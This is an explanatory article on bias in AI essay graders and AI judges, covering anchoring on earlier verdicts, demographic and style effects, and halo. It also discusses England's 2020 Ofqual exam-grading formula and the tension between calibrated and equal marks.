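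In other respects, the judges gave the notes roughly the weight they deserved as evidence. Sonnet 4.6 read a note claiming that an agent's work contained certain faults, then marked which faults on a fixed list were present. It accepted 80% of the faults that it had not already marked when the note came from a domain expert, compared with 38% when it came from an earlier AI judge. The rate was 62% when the note used the word "definitely" and 22% when it used "possibly". A note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of equal length, so in this setting the claim influenced the judge. Brown's test included this kind of control, which the experiment with random scores lacked.

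The case for showing an earlier score is weakest in a revision loop. The score belongs to an older draft, and if the same model gave it, it shares that model's bias and adds little independent evidence. GPT-4.1 gave the summary an average of 4.25 without metadata, a pass, and 3.82 with it, a fail. A writer who had fixed every fault could be told to revise again because of faults in the older draft. People may handle this better. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, ran a randomised trial with 108 researchers and found no significant evidence that reviewers stuck to their own first scores when they revised them.

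### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Leaving out the earlier verdict would remove its influence altogether. If a developer can't do that, the easiest remedy is to add an instruction. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two with GPT-4.1. One was to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. The other was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The table gives results for the summary and for the 219 compliance cases with planted labels.

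| Instruction | Summary: blind score | Summary: score with metadata | Compliance: blind accuracy | Compliance: accuracy with wrong label | Correct verdicts flipped to the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning did not make GPT-4.1 more resistant to the metadata. It increased the effect on the summary from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Among the compliance cases, GPT-4.1 became less accurate on the 219 in the table, with or without a label, but it corrected more of the classifier's 222 errors. That share rose from 21.6% to 36.9% without the label and from 11.3% to 22.5% with it. Over all 441 cases, its correct verdicts rose from 215 to 231 without labels, and from 175 to 187 with a wrong label on every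 case. The wrong labels reduced its correct verdicts by 44, compared with 40 when it had no extra instruction.

The warning worked better on the compliance cases. On the 219 with planted labels, it reduced the average loss of accuracy to zero, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. On the classifier's 222 errors, GPT-4.1 still corrected 22.5% when it saw the label, compared with 29.7% when it didn't. Over all 441 cases, wrong labels reduced its correct verdicts by only 16, to 213, almost as many as the 215 it got with neither label nor warning.

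With the warning, GPT-4.1's score for the summary still fell by 0.46 points, slightly more than without it. GPT-4.1 now took off about the same amount whatever the prior score was, so the warning had removed the part of the effect that resembled weighing evidence. This was a single text, and a warning might work better on others.

Warnings have worked better against some other cues. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one cited invented research. A warning about such citations raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, and that of Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking the judge to criticise its first verdict for bias and then decide again improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. But the citations always supported the wrong answer, so a judge could only gain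 by ignoring them.

Warning a judge about earlier verdicts can also make it ignore correct ones. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should not defer to one. False notes then overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Harmful changes fell by a larger proportion than helpful ones, so the warned judge was somewhat more selective, but it lost most of the benefit of true notes. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing exactly what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well in practice. They conclude that judges need "calibration, not censorship", and should credit an earlier verdict only when their own investigation supports it.

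Training may achieve this better than an instruction. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models resist misleading cues, then tested them on appeals to authority that supported the right answer. The models accepted these appeals 89.3% of the time, up from 84.7% before training, and the accuracy they gained from them rose from 7.3 to 12.7 points.

### Other students' work in the same chat

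In a long grading chat, the earlier scores the judge sees are for other people's work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using reports on research papers from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports in three ways: each in a separate chat, all in one chat in alphabetical order by file name, and all in one chat in reverse order. Zhou and colleagues ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

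Grades with a history differed significantly from grades without one, whether the reports came in alphabetical or reverse order. On a scale where 1 means two sets of grades rank students identically, agreement was 0.37 between separate grading and alphabetical order, 0.51 between separate grading and reverse order, and 0.53 between the two orders. When Grok graded all 180 reports from the course separately, its repeat runs agreed at 0.67 or higher. A student's rank therefore depended partly on where the report's file name fell in the alphabet.

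The evidence that a history also makes the grades less accurate is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the reports with low human grades Grok also placed in its bottom fifth. The share was 42% for separate grading, 33% for alphabetical order and 25% for reverse order. Those percentages would fit 12 such reports, of which Grok found five, four and three respectively.

The study also doesn't show what in the history changed the grades. Grok may have anchored on earlier grades, compared each report with the ones before it, or attended less to the current report as the prompt grew longer. Testing a history that keeps the reports but omits the grades would help separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues advise teachers to start a new session for each batch of reports. Their results better support a new session for every report, because a history would still build up within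 a batch.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) points out that a model marking each answer separately cannot detect its own inconsistencies, whereas human graders calibrate on sample answers and compare borderline cases. Showing the model the same scored example with every answer would give it a standard without making grades depend on the order in which answers are marked.

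The gain from showing a judge a scored example may be small. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judges pick the best of four answers. One scored example raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points from a baseline of 71.7%, but it added almost nothing once they averaged eight scores for each answer. The example also needs to be chosen carefully, because its score can pull the judge's scores toward it. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) showed judges a reference answer with a score from 1 to 5. When that score was 1 to 4, three of the five judges tended to give similar scores to the work they were grading. A reference with full marks did not have this effect, and it brought the judges' scores closest to those of human markers.

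## Student essays and what the grader infers about the student

An essay can contain clues about its writer even after the student's name is removed. Quinn (2022) gave teachers the same second-grade story in two versions, which differed only in the names of the student writer's brother and the brother's friend. According to The Hechinger Report, about 30% of teachers placed the story at grade level or above when the brother was Dashawn, and 35% did when he was Connor. A missing article or an odd preposition may also suggest that English is not the writer's first language. A grader that expects weaker essays from such writers could then let that expectation affect the grade, even though nobody has told it anything about the student.

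### What GPT-4o guessed about the writers

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, looked for this in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They started with more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They excluded topics that depended on articles missing from the collection, topics without demographic information, and essays used as examples in the prompts. This left 5,592 essays on six topics, 561 of them by non-native speakers of English.

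GPT-4o processed each essay in three separate sessions. In one it guessed whether the writer was male or female, and in another whether the writer was a native or non-native speaker. It could answer "uncertain" to either question. In the third it scored the essay from 1 to 6, using a rubric and three scored examples. Yang and colleagues repeated everything five times with reworded prompts, then took the majority guess and the average score.

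GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, and was right about 92% of those. It guessed first language for 99% and was right 82% of the time. Always answering "native" would have done better, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. On essays about summer projects, GPT-4o made about 115 wrong guesses although only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native, so it must have mistaken many native speakers for non-native ones. It did better than always answering "native" on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It was right 86% of the time there, compared with 75% for always answering "native", so it did pick up some real evidence of first language.

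Yang and colleagues measured bias by comparing GPT-4o's scores with those of trained human raters. When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a writer's first language, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or answered "uncertain", the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. Gender made little difference either way.

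They also fitted a regression that can be used to calculate the average error for each combination of writer and guess. Like the regression, the table counts the rare "uncertain" answers as wrong guesses.

| Writer | GPT-4o guessed native | GPT-4o guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Errors were larger when GPT-4o classified the writer as a non-native speaker, even if the classification was wrong. The effect was about twice as large for writers who really were non-native speakers.

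It is unclear from this result whether non-native writers lost marks or gained them. The errors in the regression seem to have a direction, since some baseline values are negative, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether a positive error means a mark that was too high or too low. The result also varied by topic. For non-native writers, correct identification was associated with a significantly higher error on three topics, a significantly lower error on one, and no clear effect on the other two. Two thirds of the non-native writers had written about distance learning, so the combined figures depend heavily on that topic.

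### Whether the guess caused the error

The guess cannot have changed the score, because GPT-4o was not shown it when scoring. GPT-4o may have made a similar inference unprompted while scoring, or the same features of the essay could have led to both the guess and the score. An essay full of unusual phrasing is easy to identify as non-native, and the phrasing may also separately push the model's score away from the human one. The native speakers whom GPT-4o misidentified fit either explanation, since their essays presumably contained some of the same phrasing.

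Some experiments can help separate the two by keeping the essay the same and changing what the grader is told about the student. *Implicit bias in large language models* (Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac, 2024; preprint November 2023) was an early example. It paired identical student writing with descriptions of the student's race, income and type of school, and had ChatGPT 3.5 grade it. Scores for students described as Black and White did not differ significantly. Mishra's blog post on the preprint, *BAIS* (2023), describes substantial gaps between low-income or public-school students and affluent students at elite private schools.

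Warr and her co-authors interpreted these gaps as implicit racial bias, because income and school type correlate with race in the United States. The design doesn't establish this, since ChatGPT may have been responding to poverty or private schooling itself. That would also be unfair to the student, but for a different reason. The model is also three years old. And because the experiment gave the grader facts about the student, it cannot show that a grader infers such facts on its own.

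A stated attribute may change the feedback a student gets without changing the score. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models write feedback on 600 eighth-grade essays. When the prompt described the student by race, disability or status as an English language learner, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantive criticism of the same essay. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Students who get this kind of feedback may miss advice that would have improved their next essay.

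### The same answer in a different style

The other kind of experiment keeps the content and changes the phrasing. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote a good answer to each of 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then wrote three more versions of each answer with the same reasoning and result, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. An informal maths answer might begin "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", while a non-native one had "2x is becoming 8".

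Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the versions from 1 to 10. They marked the essays down despite instructions to judge the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In maths and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant (non-native phrasing lowered Qwen's maths scores by 0.40 points), which could easily be chance.

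The graders took off more marks for informal language than for non-native phrasing, so assumptions about non-native speakers cannot fully explain the lower scores. The graders may have preferred formal writing, or associated slang with weaker students of any background. The maths result offers limited reassurance because the answers were all good and most received nearly full marks. There is more room for bias when an answer is half right and the grader has to infer what the student meant.

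Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, compared how an expert and eleven automated graders, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, rated the understanding shown in 116 short texts by German ninth-graders. The students explained why an astronaut cannot hear a colleague shouting in space, but can once their helmets touch. The expert had rated each text for understanding, from 0 to 2, and separately for language, from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

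All eleven graders were more likely to underrate a student's understanding when the language was weaker. Each point lower on the language scale multiplied the odds of an underestimate by 1.3 to 3.9, depending on the grader, but the effect was significant for only five. Real students wrote the texts, so the study cannot rule out that other differences between the texts explain the effect. The language rating also covered precision of vocabulary, and imprecise words can reflect imprecise understanding.

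Newer models can ignore some differences in style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in grammatical English with features typical of either native or non-native academic writing. None of six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, significantly preferred one version, and average scores differed by at most 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The reviewers could detect the difference, and when told to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. These results may differ from those for the essay graders because the models are better, the rewritten papers had no grammatical errors, or the task was different.

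The same reviewers did respond to confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version of a paper a higher score than the cautious version in 40% of cases and a lower one in 6%.

### When fluency belongs in the mark

Whether any of this is bias depends on what the mark is supposed to measure. Clumsy sentences should lower the mark in an English exam, which tests the quality of the writing, but not in a maths exam if the solution is correct. Testing specialists call the quality that a test should measure its construct. Feser and Tschisgale define a grader as biased if features irrelevant to the construct systematically influence its scores.

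To test whether a feature of an essay is relevant, one can write down what the mark should measure and ask whether changing that feature alone would make the essay better or worse by that standard. If it would, the feature is relevant and should affect the mark by as much as the rubric allows and no more. If the feature affects the mark only because certain students tend to write that way, it is a proxy for the group.

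The name of a pupil's brother is irrelevant to any writing test. A missing "a" or "the" matters in an English test but not in algebra. In a physics explanation, it matters only if it leaves real doubt about what the student understood. A marker who can tell that the student has the right idea should give full credit. Cautious wording in a scientific paper is harder to judge because a reviewer may fairly give less credit for a weaker claim, and adding "may" and "appears" to every sentence can weaken the claims as well as the tone. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to keep the claims the same, but the cautious versions scored lowest on their automated check of factual consistency.

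In history and civics essays, clear expression is hard to separate from the argument, and a rubric may reward both. Jadhav's essays may have lost some points because slang made an argument less exact. But the prompt had excluded style from the mark, so the graders should not have deducted points for style itself.

The rule does not settle every case, even when the test is meant to measure language. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The model saw only the question and the essay. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band (low, medium or high), the model scored writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than writers whose first language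 was Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

German speakers, 61% of whose essays were in the high band, received the largest bonus for their band, while Japanese speakers, with 17%, shared the largest penalty with Korean speakers. Across all eleven languages, the ranking by share of high essays almost matches the ranking by bonus (a rank correlation of about 0.96). A grader with a prior about each language group would produce this pattern, but a grader without one could too. Essays from a group with many strong writers are probably nearer the top of each band, and three bands are too coarse to show this. Gayed points out that the raters' original scores, or a second human rating, would help to decide between the two explanations.

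A proxy may even make marks more accurate on average. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used questions from a Californian science test. In the largest set of questions, human markers typically scored English learners about 0.54 points lower than other students on a scale from 0 to 2. Under the shrinkage formula, a grader unsure about a short answer should lean toward a lower mark when the phrasing suggests that an English learner wrote it. A learner who had understood the science would then lose marks because of how other learners did, much as pupils in England in 2020 could lose marks because of their school's past results.

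The automated graders in that study did not widen the gap. After training on tens of thousands of human-marked answers, a small language model reproduced it almost exactly, at 0.543 points compared with the human markers' 0.539. Even with about a thousand answers from English learners, the study found no significant distortion. The graders could still be unfair, though, because if human markers underrate answers in weak English, models trained on their marks would too.

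### One impression across every sub-score

Many rubrics mark language and argument separately, which should keep weak grammar from affecting the mark for reasoning. This works only if the grader judges the two separately. The halo effect, in which one overall impression affects every sub-score, can prevent that.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of twelve AI essay graders, measured halo on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each with five sub-scores. Good essays tend to score well on every criterion, so a high correlation between sub-scores isn't by itself evidence of halo. The audit therefore used a statistical model to subtract the scores predicted from essay quality, grader severity and criterion difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining deviations correlated across criteria. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the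 graders.

Human raters show halo too. The comparison planned before data collection suggested slightly more halo in the AI graders, but the human raters in it had marked different essays on a different rubric. A later check used the same essays and sub-scores for both groups and found less halo in the AI graders. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other set, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The later check is better matched, but its human figures changed a great deal with the method of calculation, and the audit does not conclude which group shows more halo.

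The audit also tested a remedy: scoring each dimension in a separate call, without showing the grader its other sub-scores. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 essays this way. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. The audit added this test to its registered plan later. The test measured halo, not accuracy, and halo could have fallen partly because separate calls add random error to each sub-score.

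Using a separate call for each sub-score stops one from influencing the next, as does leaving out earlier scores. But every call still contains the whole essay, so the prose can still affect each score. Jadhav's graders gave only a content score and still took off up to 1.9 points for style. The essays in the audit had no demographic information, so it could not test whether separate scoring helps non-native writers. Running Jadhav's rewritten essays through separate calls would directly test whether the argument score stays the same, as it should, when only the phrasing changes.

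## England's 2020 exam grades: a school's record against a pupil's work

In March 2020, the British government closed England's schools because of the coronavirus pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams, including A levels, which pupils take at 18 and universities use to choose their students. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had the exam boards calculate grades from teachers' rankings and each school's past results. They used a statistical formula with published steps, not a model that had learned to mark from examples, and nobody at the exam boards read the pupils' work to produce the grades. But the formula openly let a group's record affect an individual's mark, which many AI judges seem to do without being told to.

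### Grades and rankings from teachers

For each subject, schools submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains that people compare two pupils more reliably than they match one pupil to an abstract standard. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low, but predictions and results still correlated at 0.76 to 0.85. For example, a teacher who predicts one grade too high for every pupil still puts the pupils in the right order.

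The education secretary had also told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. In most classes, the exam boards therefore used the teachers' ranking of pupils and ignored the teachers' grades. The boards assigned grades in the order of that ranking, and the number of pupils who got each grade depended largely on the school's record.

### One class through the formula

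In an invented example, a class of 20 pupils is taking a subject that 60 pupils at their school took over the previous three years. Six of the 60 got an A, three failed, and none got an A*, the top grade.

The formula starts from this record and adjusts it if the current pupils did better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. To make the adjustment, the exam boards divided pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE result, and worked out what share of each band had gone on to get each A-level grade in the subject. They then applied these national rates to the school's past pupils and to its current ones. For each grade,

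P = c + r × (q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or higher, p is the share that the national rates predict for those past pupils, and q is the share they predict for the current class. The factor r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records in the past group or the current one, whichever is lower. The result, P, is the share of the class due to get that grade or higher.

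If the class has the same GCSE results as earlier classes, q equals p and the class's predicted grades match the school's past distribution. A school with no past A* grades is therefore predicted none in 2020.

Now suppose the class matches its predecessors except that Ruth, a pupil in the top band, replaces someone in the fifth band from the top. Her teachers rank her first and submit an A* for her. GCSE records exist for 18 of the 20 pupils and for a larger share of the past ones, so r is 0.9. In Ofqual's example of a national table, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth. Spread over 18 pupils, that difference raises the predicted share of A*s by 2.0 percentage points, or 1.8 after multiplying by r.

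| Grade | Past pupils with this grade or higher | Adjustment for Ruth's GCSEs, in points | Predicted share this year | Ranks that get this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | none |
| A | 10% | +3.6 | 13.6% | 1–3 |
| B | 35% | +3.4 | 38.4% | 4–8 |
| C | 65% | +2.0 | 67.0% | 9–13 |
| D | 85% | +0.7 | 85.7% | 14–17 |
| E | 95% | +0.1 | 95.1% | 18–19 |
| Fail | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

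In a class of 20, 1.8% is about a third of a pupil, which rounds to zero, so Ruth gets an A. Her GCSE results raise the number of As the class is due from two to three. They lift the pupil ranked third from a B to an A and the pupil ranked eighth from a C to a B, but don't change Ruth's own grade. The pupil ranked last fails because 5% of past pupils failed, even if the teachers expected him to get a C.

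One more stage could change these grades. The exam boards converted each pupil's position into a notional mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and then moved the national grade boundaries until the national results matched the prediction. An A* provisionally began at 600. Ruth's mark works out at 594, so she would get an A* only if the boundary fell to 594 or lower.

Ofqual's first stated aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, but its formula reproduced a distribution of grades, which can give a different result. Suppose the three lowest-ranked pupils each had a one-in-three chance of failing. Each would most likely pass, but the expected number of failures among them is one, so the formula fails whoever is ranked last.

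### Small classes and private candidates

Past results are a poor guide to a very small class, so Ofqual made an exception. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the current number of pupils and the past total, an average that stays low if either number is low. Below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Above 15, teachers influenced the results only through their ranking of pupils. Between 5 and 15, the exam boards mixed the two distributions. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a size of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. Ruth's class has a size of 30. She would have received her A* in a class of 3 with 9 past pupils, which has a size of 4.5.

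The exception for schools with few pupils in a subject favoured subjects that few pupils take. In Latin, 72% of schools had few enough pupils to use the teachers' grades alone, and the national share of pupils with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools had few enough pupils, and the share was 0.4 points above the prediction.

The grading algorithm probably favoured private schools. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual said the variation reflected differences like those seen in any year, but the gap between the largest and smallest changes among the six types of school was 4.4 points, compared with 2.7 the year before. Smaller classes are a likely reason for the larger rise at private schools, although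 Ofqual's figures by type of school do not isolate their effect.

Ofqual also treated private candidates, who enter an exam through a school that has not taught them, differently. It doubted that a school's past results should apply to them, because the school's teaching would have had little or no effect on how they did. The exam boards therefore left them out of the calculation and added them to the ranking afterwards. A private candidate ranked above all the school's own pupils got the grade the school had submitted, provided it was no lower than the next pupil's. If Ruth had been a private candidate at the same school, with the same ranking and submitted grade, she would have got an A*.

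### The results and their withdrawal

The A-level results came out on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 58.7% matched what the teachers had submitted, 2.2% were higher and 39.1%, or about 281,000, were lower. Some 25,000 were lower by two grades or more. Nationally, the results were still slightly better than in 2019.

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
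|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| A or higher | 25.2% | 37.7% | 27.6% |
| B or higher | 51.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |

The calculated grades "did not command public confidence" (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, 2021), and Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue them. It made the decision on 17 August, four days after the results, according to a notice on its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Pupils received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

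Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used different formulas based on similar ideas, and they withdrew their results too. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed all four nations' approaches. It found that the regulators had checked aggregate results extensively, but that people had looked at few individual results before release. The regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. The review concluded that they could have predicted the concern about pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions, and should have examined such cases beforehand.

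### Why equal marks and calibrated marks conflict

A better formula could have avoided some of Ruth's misfortune, for example by recording how far she was ahead of the second pupil and not just that she was ahead. But even the best statistical estimate of each pupil's merit can give different marks to equally good pupils, as the earlier shrinkage example shows.

If two groups average 70 and 60 and the reading error is 10, two pupils whose true merit is 80, one from each group, can expect calibrated scores of 75 and 70. If the grader instead reports the readings without shrinkage, both pupils can expect 80, but the scores are no longer calibrated. Pupils who score 80 then have an average merit of 75 in the first group and 70 in the second. High merit is rarer in the second group, so luck accounts for more of a high reading there.

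| | Group averaging 70 | Group averaging 60 |
|---|---|---|
| With shrinkage: expected score of a pupil whose merit is 80 | 75 | 70 |
| With shrinkage: average merit of pupils who score 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Without shrinkage: expected score of a pupil whose merit is 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Without shrinkage: average merit of pupils who score 80 | 75 | 70 |

Choosing some other weight does not help. Let the score be a + b × reading, where the grader may pick a different a and b for each group. A pupil of merit t can expect a score of a + b × t. For equal merit to earn equal marks at every level, both groups must have the same a and the same b. Calibration requires the score to equal the best estimate of merit, which is w × reading + (1 − w) × group average. That makes b equal to w, and a equal to (1 − w) × group average. The two groups can then share the same a only if

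(1 − w) × (70 − 60) = 0.

This fails unless w is 1, which means the readings contain no error. For groups in general, it also holds if their averages are equal.

A grader can compromise by shrinking scores only part of the way toward the separate group averages. If the scores are pulled toward 67.5 and 62.5, for example, pupils of equal merit in different groups differ by 2.5 points in expected score, and those with equal scores differ by 2.5 points in average merit. The two gaps still add up to 5 points. A more accurate reading reduces that total, to 2 points if the reading error is 5 instead of 10.

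Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a pupil meets a pass standard. For any score that is calibrated overall, a weighted sum of the two kinds of unfairness equals the score's average squared error times the difference in group representation between pupils who meet the standard and those who don't. They also show that the conflict is not inevitable when outcomes can take many values, so the proof above covers only straight-line scores with bell-curve merit and error.

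The formula long predates this debate. The American psychologist Truman Kelley applied it to test scores in the 1920s. The statistician Howard Wainer later used the name Kelley's paradox for its uncomfortable consequence that two people with the same test score should get different estimates if their groups have different averages. In *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences* (2007), he and Lisa Brown illustrated it with scores from the American medical school admission test and a later licensing exam. The arithmetic is sound, but it seems paradoxical because people expect a score to be both the best guess about a person and a fair reward for that person's performance.

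In a normal year, English exams aim to give equal work equal marks, whatever school the pupil attends. Marks are imprecise, because markers differ and a pupil may be lucky with the questions, but nobody adjusts them toward the school's average. In 2020 there were no scripts, and Ofqual relied on the school's record far more heavily than Kelley's formula would for a pupil with a moderately reliable score. In a large class, a teacher's judgment that a pupil deserved an A* rather than an A counted only if it changed the ranking of pupils.

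### The case for the formula

Ofqual had good reasons not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. The share of A*s would have risen by 6.2 percentage points in a year, and pupils from 2019 and 2021 would have had to compete for university places and jobs with people who had been graded more generously. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Each prediction might be reasonable, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam, so the grades could be too high overall without any teacher cheating.

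Using teachers' grades would also have made results depend on a different kind of luck, which was how generously a pupil's school predicted grades. A pupil at a cautious school would have done worse than an equally good pupil at a generous one. The formula removed the advantage of generous predictions wherever classes were large.

The evidence that Ofqual's model was more accurate than the teachers is weaker. Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results and found that, among schools with at least ten entries, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a pupil can lose a university place over one grade, and the test assumed that teachers had ranked every pupil correctly. Ofqual could not run the same test on teachers' grades because it had no comparable ones from earlier years. Tes, an education magazine, reported that Sir Jon Coles told Britain's Covid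 inquiry he had warned the education secretary that nobody could "accurately model" the grades.

Ofqual also pointed out that the formula was about as accurate as ordinary exam marking is consistent. Even if the error rates are equal, the errors affect different pupils. An examiner is about as likely to misjudge a script at one school as at another. The formula's errors fell most heavily on pupils unlike those their school had taught before, such as a brilliant pupil at a school with modest results, or a solid pupil ranked last in a class where earlier pupils had failed.

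Pupils at improving schools could also lose out. Ofqual considered projecting each school's trend forward but decided against it, because few trends lasted. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. Ignoring trends was sensible for forecasting, but it did not help pupils at the few schools that did keep improving.

In their own analyses, the regulators found that the formula did not widen the gaps between richer and poorer pupils. The Office for Statistics Regulation accepted this, but thought the public's belief that the gaps had widened was a key cause of the anger. Not widening the gaps was a modest achievement, since past results already reflected earlier disadvantage.

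Ofqual also considered adjusting grades by poverty, ethnicity or sex to reproduce the usual differences between groups, in case teachers had been biased. It rejected the idea partly because this would have moved some pupils above their classmates on account of their background. A pupil at a low-performing school could object in much the same way to being graded below an equally good pupil at another school.

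### Whether a school's record is evidence about a pupil

Ruth can accept every statistic in Ofqual's defence and still object that she deserved a grade which didn't depend on what other people had done. Philosophers of law have studied a similar complaint about trials, where most people think it wrong to hold someone liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics make liability probable.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), discusses an accident caused by an unidentified taxi in a town where one company runs six cabs in ten. The company is probably responsible, but its share of the cabs seems a poor reason to make it pay. An eyewitness report of the cab's colour is better evidence, even if the witness is sometimes wrong. Thomson explains that individualized evidence has an appropriate causal connection to the fact in question. The cab's colour helps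 explain the witness's report, whereas the accident has nothing to do with the company's market share.

The school's record may pass this test, because a causal connection can run through a shared cause. Nothing about Ruth caused earlier pupils to miss an A*, but if poor teaching held them back, the same teaching may have held Ruth back. The formula was better suited to detecting this than its critics often allowed. When every pupil has a GCSE record, r is 1 and the formula can be rewritten as P = q + (c − p). The prediction is then what pupils with these GCSE results achieve nationally, adjusted for how much better or worse the school's past pupils did than their own GCSE results predicted. This adjustment roughly measures what the school adds. Ofqual exempted private candidates because the school had not taught them, which relies on the same causal idea.

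But Ruth's school provides very little evidence of this kind. Suppose the national rates predicted that 2% of its 60 past pupils, or 1.2 pupils, would get an A*. If each had the same independent chance, a school with average teaching would have no A*s about 30% of the time. Three years without one could easily be chance, but the formula treated it as a fact about the school. Shrinking the school's record toward the national rate would have dealt with this and been better statistics. By Thomson's test, Ruth therefore has a strong complaint, but a pupil at a school with hundreds of past entrants and consistently poor results for their ability would have a weaker one.

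David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher look for a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They ask whether a belief is sensitive, meaning we would not have held it if it were false. A witness who saw a red cab would probably have said something else if the cab had been green, but the company's share of the cabs would have been the same whichever cab caused the accident.

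The conclusion that Ruth is not an A* pupil fails the test, because if she had been one, she would still have been ranked first and got an A. Likewise, the pupil ranked last of the 20 would still have failed if he had been good enough to pass but remained the weakest in the class. The ranking makes grades in the middle somewhat more sensitive to ability, because a better pupil would have ranked higher and might have earned a better grade. But if the whole class had improved equally between its GCSEs and its A levels, every grade would have stayed the same.

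Enoch and his co-authors think sensitivity matters to the law because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. A person gains little by obeying the law if courts decide liability by how people like them behave. A permanent version of Ofqual's formula would have this fault, since a pupil in Ruth's position could gain nothing by working harder once she was safely first, and her classmates could gain only by overtaking one another. But in 2020 the exam boards applied the formula after teaching had stopped, to pupils who had prepared for ordinary exams. On this view, the formula was much easier to defend as a single emergency measure than it would be as a regular way of grading.

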